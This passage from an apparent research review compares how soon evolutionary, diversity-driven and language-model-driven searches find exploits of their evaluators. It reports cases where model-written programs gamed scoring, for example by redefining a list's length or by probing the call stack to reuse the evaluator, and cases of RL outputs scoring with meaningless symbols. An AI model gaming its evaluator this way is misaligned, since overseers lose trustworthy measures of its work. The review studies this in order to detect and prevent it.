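The advantage over objective-driven search extends beyond a few hand-made mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, by Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), reports tests on four designed mazes and 60 generated ones. Their surprise search uses recent generations to predict where the population will go next, and rewards robots that go somewhere else. Surprise search and novelty search both reached the goal significantly faster than objective-driven search.

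Scores based on resemblance to a target can be deceptive outside mazes too. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) recall trying to recreate a picture of a skull that Picbreeder's users had evolved in 74 generations. They rewarded images for resembling the skull, and all 20 runs failed, though each lasted 30,000 generations. The failed runs show that the images on the way to the skull did not look enough like a skull to survive. Picbreeder's users chose parents by eye, so their success is little evidence about novelty search.

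### When novelty search fails

Removing two outer walls from the hard maze nearly eliminated the benefit of novelty search. Novelty search solved this open maze in five of 100 runs and objective-driven search solved it in two, a difference that could easily be chance. A robot could score as novel by wandering in a slightly new direction across the empty space outside, which did not help the search solve the maze. These robots come close to exploiting the novelty score itself. Woolley and Stanley also warn that novelty search gets lost in large, unrestricted spaces.

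The description of behaviour also affects the speed of novelty search, but a more detailed description doesn't always slow it down. Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, giving a description of 400 numbers, and novelty search was not significantly slower. They also divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. The search still succeeded, but it took an average of 117,107 evaluations, about three times as many as before.

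Novelty search did much worse when robots were described only by their distance from the goal, solving the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. That description treats robots in different places as the same if they are equally far from the goal. A robot on the right route may then not count as novel because another has already stopped in a dead end at the same distance. The search can lose the intermediate candidates that lead to an exploit in the same way, if the chosen measure groups them with ordinary candidates.

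### What mazes can tell us about exploits

Reaching the goal of a maze is not an exploit, because the designer wanted it. The maze results apply to exploits only where the search must pass through low-scoring candidates to find them, as it must to reach the goal. Novelty search would then have a large advantage.

Many exploits seem to be in the opposite position. Sims's towers probably scored higher with every increase in height, much as a robot scores higher the further it goes into a dead end near the goal. A robot stuck in such a dead end resembles a mild exploit, since it earns a good score without being on a route to the goal. Robots from the objective-driven runs clustered in these dead ends, whereas novelty search spread its robots more evenly. If robots stuck in dead ends count as exploits, objective-driven search probably produces more of them than novelty search, although Lehman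 and Stanley did not record when the first one appeared.

### Proven running times for MAP-Elites

The runtime theorems show the same trade-off. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) analyses a simple form of MAP-Elites on strings of *L* bits, with one cell for each possible number of ones. It proves that the algorithm fills every cell in time at most proportional to *L*² log *L*, whatever the scoring function.

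Trap's score leads search away from the best string but depends only on the number of ones, so MAP-Elites finds the best string as soon as it fills the right cell. For 50 bits and the usual mutation rate, the proof gives an upper limit of about 62,000 evaluations, compared with roughly 10⁸⁵ for the (1+1) EA.

On OneMax, where every correct bit raises the score, MAP-Elites takes longer than the (1+1) EA by a factor proportional to *L*. Its cells preserve strings far from the best one, and it spends most of its evaluations altering them.

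Objective-driven search should reach the exploit first if it is at the top of an easy slope, but MAP-Elites should reach it far sooner if it is Trap's isolated string.

That margin depends on well-chosen cells. Bossek and Sudholt note that swapping the meaning of zero and one for some of the bits, without changing the cells, invalidates their proof for Trap. The number of ones in a string would then be a poor guide to how close it is to the best string. With wider cells, each covering *k* different counts of ones, moving to the next cell may take *k* simultaneous bit changes, and the time to fill all the cells can grow exponentially with *k*.

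MAP-Elites can also fill a cell without finding the best string in it. About 126 trillion 50-bit strings have exactly 25 ones, and they all share one cell. If only one of them is an exploit and the others all have the same score, MAP-Elites has almost nothing to guide it to the exploit.

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) makes an unusually fair comparison between MAP-Elites and an objective-driven algorithm. Both use the same mutation and choose parents at random in the same way, and the objective-driven algorithm's population is as large as the MAP-Elites archive. A new candidate in MAP-Elites competes only with the occupant of its cell, while in the other algorithm it competes with the worst member of the whole population.

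In one problem Qian and colleagues studied, an algorithm must choose a limited number of items, and each item adds less value to a larger set than to a smaller one. MAP-Elites is guaranteed to reach about 63% of the best possible value in polynomial time, but they constructed a case where the objective-driven algorithm needs exponential time to reach even about half. In another problem, set cover, the algorithm must cover *m* elements using sets with the smallest total weight. MAP-Elites finds a solution with at most ln *m* + 1 times the minimum weight, while the objective-driven algorithm can take exponential time to get below 2^(*m*+1)/*m* times the minimum. With 20 elements, these bounds are about 4 and 105,000 times the minimum. These are worst cases, and the theorems don't show how often such problems occur.

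There is less theory about novelty search. Qian and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Doncieux and colleagues that it eventually behaves like uniform sampling of behaviours. If so, the wait for an exploit depends on the exploit's share of the possible behaviours, which can be much larger than its share of the candidates. An exploit that only one candidate in a million produces might account for 1% of all behaviours. Novelty search would then find it in about 100 evaluations once it was sampling uniformly, compared with a million for random candidates. Reaching uniform sampling could itself take a long time, though.

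### The gripper and the elbow-walker

Two anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues involve MAP-Elites. In one, the robot arm forced its disabled gripper open around a box. Ecarlat and colleagues wanted controllers that would move the box to as many places on the table as possible. Forced grasping could fill many more MAP-Elites cells than pushing, because an arm that holds the box can take it almost anywhere.

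This is an exploit if the task was to move the box without grasping it, because the arm scored well while breaking a rule that the evaluator did not check. If the task was only to move the box, the arm succeeded. Lehman and colleagues list the case under bugs and say that it undermined the researchers' intent, so the first reading is reasonable, but the case is much less clear than Sims's towers.

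The other anecdote comes from Antoine Cully and colleagues, who wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. Before any damage, they used MAP-Elites in simulation to collect many different gaits. Each cell specified how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and the search looked for the fastest gait in every cell. The team assumed that the cell where no foot ever touches the ground would stay empty. MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

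The elbow-walker is a valid solution, and Lehman and colleagues list it as one, because it really did walk without using its feet. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, while the robot got into position, but the robot did not need that allowance to keep walking. The gait would have been an exploit if the designers had wanted an upright robot.

Lehman and colleagues do not say how many evaluations either search used, or when either behaviour first appeared. Neither anecdote includes an objective-driven run for comparison. If ordinary walking was faster, a search for speed alone would probably have discarded the elbow-walker that MAP-Elites kept. The archive also helped the team notice the behaviour, because they watched the video after seeing that a cell they thought impossible had been filled. An unexpected entry could draw attention to a real exploit in the same way.

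### How archives keep lucky scores

A high score in an archive can also come from luck. MAP-Elites normally evaluates a candidate once and replaces it only when another candidate in the same cell scores higher. If scores vary by chance, candidates with lucky scores accumulate in the archive.

Suppose every candidate in a cell has a true score of 100, and single evaluations vary around that with a standard deviation of 10. After 1,000 candidates, the cell's recorded score will be about 132, although no candidate is better than any other. A new candidate with a true score of 110 would then usually fail to replace the recorded one.

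In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) used MAP-Elites to train a simulated one-legged hopper. The archive had 1,024 cells, based on how much of the time the foot touched the ground, and each run evaluated a million candidates once each. The best hopper had a stored score of 2,648.31, above the benchmark's 2,500-point threshold for having learned to walk, but when the researchers watched it, it hopped forward a few steps and fell.

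Tjanaka and colleagues suggest that the hopper had one unusually good attempt and that the archive kept the result. They ran stored candidates ten more times and compared the new averages with the stored scores. The new averages were lower, on average by about 509 points across the hopper archives and about 109 for the ant, a four-legged robot.

If the hopper did hop well in its only scored attempt, it is an unreliable solution rather than an exploit. Replaying that attempt with the same random numbers would show whether it did. Without this check, researchers who time exploits might count a lucky score as the first exploit.

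The same rule can help an archive keep real exploits, perhaps especially those that seldom work. The final Q\*bert network triggered its bug in only eight of 30 games, and an earlier version might have done so far less often. A search that rescores its parents each generation could easily lose such a network after one ordinary game. MAP-Elites would store the enormous score the first time it appeared and keep the network as a possible parent until something in the same cell beat it.

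The usual remedy is to evaluate each candidate several times and store the average (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023, *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies*). In the example above, testing 100 candidates ten times each would use the same 1,000 evaluations and lower the recorded score from about 132 to 108. But the search would try only a tenth as many candidates, so it could take longer to find a reliable exploit.

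### An experiment that would answer the question

None of these studies compares how soon diversity-driven and objective-driven searches find their first exploit when given equal budgets. The nearest evidence is from Nguyen and colleagues, who remark, without showing data, that MAP-Elites and single-class evolution fooled image classifiers about equally well. CacheCraft used MAP-Elites within its islands but had no objective-only runs for comparison.

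A suitable experiment would use an evaluator with a known fault that a program can detect. Cheney's soft-robot simulator would work well, because tiny robots gained speed from its long time steps. Researchers could put the fault back and simulate every fast robot again with very short steps. A robot that was fast only in the faulty simulation would count as an exploit. The second simulation would label robots without affecting selection.

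The researchers would then run objective-driven search, novelty search, MAP-Elites and random selection with the same encoding, mutations, starting robots and number of evaluations. They would record the speed of every robot, including those in novelty search, and apply the same speed threshold to all four methods.

They should also vary whether gradual improvements in speed lead to the exploit. In one version of the simulator, each reduction in body size would make a robot slightly faster. In another, medium-sized robots would be slower than large ones, and only the smallest would benefit from the fault. The first version should favour objective-driven search, and the second should favour the other two methods if their behaviour measures include body size. Repeating the second version with an unrelated measure would show how much of the advantage depends on measuring body size.

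Suppose waiting times vary as much as they would if every evaluation had the same chance of finding an exploit. Detecting a twofold difference between two methods with 80% probability would then take about 33 runs of each method that end in an exploit. If half the runs ended without one, the researchers would need about twice as many runs. They should also record when each search first finds a legitimately fast robot, because a method could halve the wait for both exploits and legitimate solutions without making an exploit more likely to come first.

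## Does informed variation find exploits faster than blind variation?

Informed variation probably needs far fewer proposals than random mutation to find an exploit that a programmer could have thought of. The advantage may be small or absent if the exploit needs only one simple change or depends on a quirk of the simulator. Much of this is inference, because none of the studies below compares how many evaluations random edits and a language model's edits take to find the first exploit in the same evaluator.

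### Language models as mutation operators

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps the evolutionary loop but uses language models to make the changes. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies a statement of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that the system can't modify. A language model reads the problem statement and proposes an edit to the program. The evaluation function scores the result, and high-scoring programs go into later prompts as examples. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. OpenEvolve is an open-source system of the same kind.

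Random edits use no information about what programs are for. A language model is trained on enormous amounts of code, as well as tests and probably accounts of people cheating on tests. Its prompt adds a description of the task and some earlier high-scoring programs, which the model can use to predict what helps. By Kronfeldner's stricter definition, this variation is directed, because earlier scores influence the next edit.

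*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) tested how much the earlier programs matter by comparing 12 versions of the loop with a simpler method. In the simpler method, the model repeatedly edited the same starting program and never saw the results. Given the same number of tokens, this method beat some of the 12 versions but not all. It typically lost on a route-planning task and typically won on a circle-packing task. The model's existing knowledge can therefore account for much of the performance without any selection, at least for ordinary solutions.

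In the full loop, the proposals also became more alike as a run went on, and the scores of the first 15 candidates helped predict the run's best score. If exploits follow the same pattern, they would tend to appear early in a run or not at all. But in CacheCraft's long run, the exploit took the lead only after more than 1,000 iterations.

### Exploits that need knowledge and exploits that don't

One AlphaEvolve user told Bäuerle and colleagues about a program that created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the program's code returns. The exploit takes only a few lines of Python, but it doesn't work until all of them are present.

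Suppose the shortest version of the exploit needs ten code fragments in the right order, and random mutation picks each from 50 possibilities. Random mutation then has about a one in 10¹⁷ chance of writing it in a single proposal. A language model can write the same code in a single proposal because it follows a standard pattern for defining a new type. The earlier test with five planted bugs showed the same gap on a small scale.

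Another exploit of this kind appeared in CloudCast, a task in which programs plan data transfers between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that some programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the call stack, the record of which functions are currently running, for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner". These programs then tried to use the evaluator itself to score several plans and return the best one.

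People often give these names to testing code, so the exploit drew on knowledge of how programmers work. GenProg could hardly have produced it unless the program already contained code for searching the stack.

The CloudCast score is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, a cost of about $99, while the exploits typically scored above 0.015, a cost below about $66. Sakarvadia and colleagues discarded every program that scored above 0.015. That rule would miss a program that searched the stack but gained little from it.

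Other reported exploits are much simpler. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which language-model agents redesign a recommendation model. The paper reports that the system cut the training batch from about 8,000 examples to about 1,000. The recommendation model had to pick the right item from those in its batch, so a smaller batch made the task easier, and a random guess would be right about eight times as often. A blind search over the same settings could find this exploit by changing one number, and each reduction in batch size would probably raise the score.

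*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly simple flaw in an AlphaEvolve search for test prompts, where the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. CacheCraft's exploit only required deleting a short piece of code, the kind of edit GenProg routinely makes.

An exploit found by a language model is therefore weak evidence about how soon blind search would find it. Random edits might take trillions of times as many proposals as the model to redefine a list, but only a few times as many to shrink a batch. Blind search could also find some exploits sooner than a language model would. SPOOF fooled image classifiers by setting scattered pixels to particular values, and a language model asked to write down an image would be unlikely to choose those values.

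### How often AlphaEvolve and similar systems produce exploits

Bäuerle and colleagues call exploits a frequent failure in their study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians typically launched a short experiment, watched what AlphaEvolve exploited, and restarted with a better evaluator before committing to a run of several days.

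AlphaEvolve's developers tried to catch exploits before the search began. They prompted a critique agent, a language model that checks an experiment's set-up for known loopholes, with the common patterns they had seen. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent identified common exploits effectively, but that others still often appeared during runs. If language models tend to repeat familiar tricks, a list of past exploits should help predict the next one, though it can't cover tricks that nobody has recorded.

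None of the accounts of AlphaEvolve, the Gemini prompts, CloudCast and RecEvolve gives the share of runs or candidates that contained an exploit, or the number of proposals before the first one. Kramár and colleagues say only that surprising failures of this sort were common. Pan and colleagues ran 41 experiments in about two days in RecEvolve's main session, but the batch-size exploit came from a separate session. If the separate session was about as long, the exploit took at most a few dozen evaluations.

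The AlphaEvolve study could probably yield real counts, because the researchers logged all the experiments, including the evaluation functions and the family trees of candidates, and could re-check stored programs as Oved and colleagues did.

For now, Vesper provides a better estimate of the exploit rate per proposal. At a constant rate of 8%, the lower of its two figures for the stronger model, the first exploit would take about 12 proposals on average. The weaker model had no recorded exploits, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's.

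A search that needs fewer proposals to find an exploit can still take longer if each proposal takes longer to generate. Oved and colleagues say that an evolutionary search with a language model requires tens of thousands of calls per run. Suppose the model produces an exploit once in 100 proposals and takes ten seconds to write each one, while random mutation produces one once in 100,000 proposals and takes almost no time. If an evaluation takes a millisecond, random mutation needs 100 seconds on average and the model needs about 1,000. But if an evaluation takes three hours, as it did in RecEvolve, the model needs about 12 days and random mutation needs about 34 years.

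### Four informed methods on the same loopholes

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) compared four ways of finding loopholes, each with the same budget. Its test set, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers built 32 of them from real regulations by removing amendments that had closed known loopholes, and kept those amendments as an answer key. Another 20 systems have planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds.

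In each case, a language model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. In one case, an airline passenger earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 for arriving. A second language model, the simulator, translates the plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their consequences from a fixed description, and adds up the points. The prompt contains an instruction to get a high score and nothing about loopholes.

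The rules change during the search. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a new rule (a patch) that forbids the trick and adds it to the next prompt. Any later plan that breaks a patch earns nothing, so the search has to find another loophole or a way around the patch's wording. The model never sees the historical amendments.

Each method could write 60 plans per case:

- Best-of-N sampling writes all 60 at once, without any patches or feedback.
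- Iterative prompting uses the same unchanged model but shows it the growing list of patches.
- EvoPrompt starts with a population of best-of-N plans. It favours high scorers as parents, asks the model to combine two of them and alter the result, and keeps the best plans.
- Reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself after each of ten rounds of six plans.

The main measure is *recall*, the share of historical amendments that match at least one plan. A plan matches an amendment if it exploits the loophole that the amendment closed. A language model judged the matches, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The table gives the average recall over the 32 historical cases, counting plans in the order the search found them.

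| Method | First plan | First five | First ten | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 33.8% | 45.6% | 51.6% | 53.8% |
| Iterative prompting | 31.9% | 40.0% | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| EvoPrompt | 43.4% | 50.3% | 53.1% | 53.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.4% | 57.2% | 60.9% | 61.3% |

The first column gives the share of known loopholes that the first successful plan covered, regardless of how many failed plans came before it, so it doesn't measure speed. A single plan can cover many loopholes, and one plan in the airline case matched nine of the ten amendments. EvoPrompt's first successful plan may have covered more loopholes than best-of-N's because combining two parents puts the tricks of both into one child.

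Some of the differences are also tiny. The published percentages are all consistent with a total of 320 amendments, or ten per case. If that is the total, reinforcement learning's first plans covered three more amendments than EvoPrompt's, and best-of-N's full recall was higher than EvoPrompt's by one amendment.

Reinforcement learning has a clearer lead in full recall, but only on the historical cases. On the planted loopholes, EvoPrompt scored slightly higher than reinforcement learning (52.4% against 52.0%). In the invented worlds, best-of-N scored highest, with 60.6% against 52.1% for reinforcement learning. These results don't establish a general ranking of the methods.

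Recall also doesn't measure whether a plan would work. A language model rated the feasibility of the historical plans from 1 to 4, and EvoPrompt's plans averaged 1.9, compared with 2.8 for reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suspect that EvoPrompt's plans often relied on invented details. EvoPrompt's recall therefore overstates how well it found working exploits.

### How much the model already knew

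The best-of-N result is the most informative for comparing informed and blind variation. Sixty independent plans from an unchanged model, with no selection or feedback, covered over half of the known loopholes. Patches, parents and crossover added nothing to EvoPrompt's full recall. Exploits were evidently very common among the starting model's proposals.

Longer reinforcement learning runs support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues extended five historical cases from 10 rounds to 100. The airline ticket case reached its highest score in the first round, and the credit card case in the second. Each round had six plans, so the best plan in both cases was among the first 12, before training could have changed the model much. The other three runs peaked at rounds 12, 36 and 50, and new loopholes continued to accumulate to the end. Similarly, some models in SimHack used the loophole before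 training began.

The model may have read about some of the historical loopholes. In the pharmaceutical case, the patches from reinforcement learning appeared in roughly the order of the real reforms: first a 2003 reform, then a restriction from a 2013 court decision, then limits that lawmakers had only proposed. Liu and colleagues treat this order only as a tendency, and the model could have learned it from text about those reforms.

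Memory of particular laws can't be the whole explanation, though, because best-of-N also did well in the invented worlds. Its full recall was 60.6% there, compared with 44.2% on the same planted loopholes in realistic settings. The model seems to detect general kinds of loophole, such as a threshold that people can stay just below.

Greater randomness may help find more loopholes even when a language model writes the proposals. In three historical cases, Liu and colleagues found that average recall rose from 57% at a temperature of 0.3 to 70% at 1.0 and 80% at 1.5. If each case has ten amendments, that is a rise from 17 to 24 out of 30, so the trend is suggestive but rests on little data.

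To test whether heavier penalties would delay exploits, the researchers also multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. The search found its first successful loophole later, but it still found most of the historical ones. This is rare direct evidence that changing the evaluator can delay the first exploit without preventing it.

SocioHack compares four methods that all use informed variation, though in different ways. Even EvoPrompt, which has the structure of an evolutionary algorithm, uses a language model to write its first population and carry out both crossover and mutation. The similar recall of EvoPrompt and best-of-N is therefore not evidence about how random mutation would perform.

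The test set could provide the missing comparison. Each case has a finite list of actions, which Liu and colleagues hid so that the model couldn't search through combinations of them. A blind search could draw random combinations from that list and send them to the same simulator. Ten actions would give only 1,024 combinations, so random sampling might find the loopholes quickly. But whoever wrote the list would already have narrowed the search considerably, since a blind search over ordinary sentences would almost never produce a readable plan.

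### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing blind variation in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They fine-tuned language models with an evolution strategy, which belongs to the family of methods that found the Q\*bert bug. Each iteration tries 30 noisy copies of a language model, whereas reinforcement learning tries different answers from one model.

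The first task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the best reinforcement-learning setting. In most cases it matched reinforcement learning's accuracy with less than a fifth of the evaluations. Blind noise can therefore efficiently improve a model that is already capable.

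The exploits appeared in the second task, where Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give concise answers to two questions, with the answers "8" and "No". The score depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, so reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which scored well.

The researchers could prevent this by adding a penalty for *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's answers had drifted from the original model's. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and showed no exploits. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 iterations, and the table gives averages and standard deviations.

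| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Exploits seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategy, less noise | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
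| Evolution strategy, more noise | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

The averages leave out the models that exploited the score, so the first two rows describe only the runs that didn't. Qiu and colleagues don't say how many runs they left out or when the exploits began. The evolution strategy produced no exploits, but it had only eight runs, so its true rate could be as high as 31% per run at 95% confidence.

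Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for why reinforcement learning and evolution strategies behave so differently. Reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every token, so it has many chances to hit on a single token that exploits the score. An evolution strategy adds noise to the weights once, then lets each noisy copy answer without further randomness. It also favours models whose noisy copies score well on average, so it should avoid an exploit that only works with very precise weights. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for these explanations yet.

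Suppose an exploit scores 10 but still works in only one of 20 noisy copies, and the others score zero, for an average of 0.5. An honest solution that scores 8 and still works in 18 of 20 copies averages 7.2, so the evolution strategy would move towards the honest solution even if it had already found the exploit.

### Slower discovery or a different optimum?

The evolution strategy might have avoided the exploit because it never found it, or because it found it and moved elsewhere. Its rewards were as high as reinforcement learning's after the same number of iterations and answers, which suggests that it wasn't slower at raising the score in general.

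The scoring rule makes it plausible that the two methods found different optima. Any single character is as long as "8", so a meaningless symbol earns the same reward as the correct answer, and a better search wouldn't necessarily favor the symbol. Both methods could reach the maximum, and which answer they settled on would depend on where they started and how they moved. The original model could already answer the questions, so a method that changed it only slightly would tend to keep the correct answers.

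The divergence figures only partly support this. The evolution strategy stayed much closer to the original model than reinforcement learning did when it used less noise, but with more noise it diverged about as much as the unpenalised reinforcement-learning runs that hadn't exploited the score. The two penalised settings with no exploits diverged even more. Distance from the original model therefore doesn't explain the difference by itself.

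The search may have produced an exploit even if the final model doesn't use one. As in the Q\*bert search, a few of the 30,000 noisy copies in each run may have exploited the score but barely moved the central model. The time to first exploit, counted in evaluations, could then be short.

Two further tests would help separate the explanations. Researchers could check every noisy copy's answers for meaningless symbols to see when the first exploit occurred. They could also start the evolution strategy from a model that already exploits the score. If the model returned to sensible answers, that would mean the strategy favours a different optimum. If the model kept the exploit, the strategy's earlier success probably came from not finding the exploit or not pursuing it.

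Even clear answers would apply only partly to blind variation in general, because the two methods differ in where they add randomness as well as in whether they use a gradient. Either difference could affect the exploits they find. An evolution strategy can also find exploits, as the Q\*bert bug shows.
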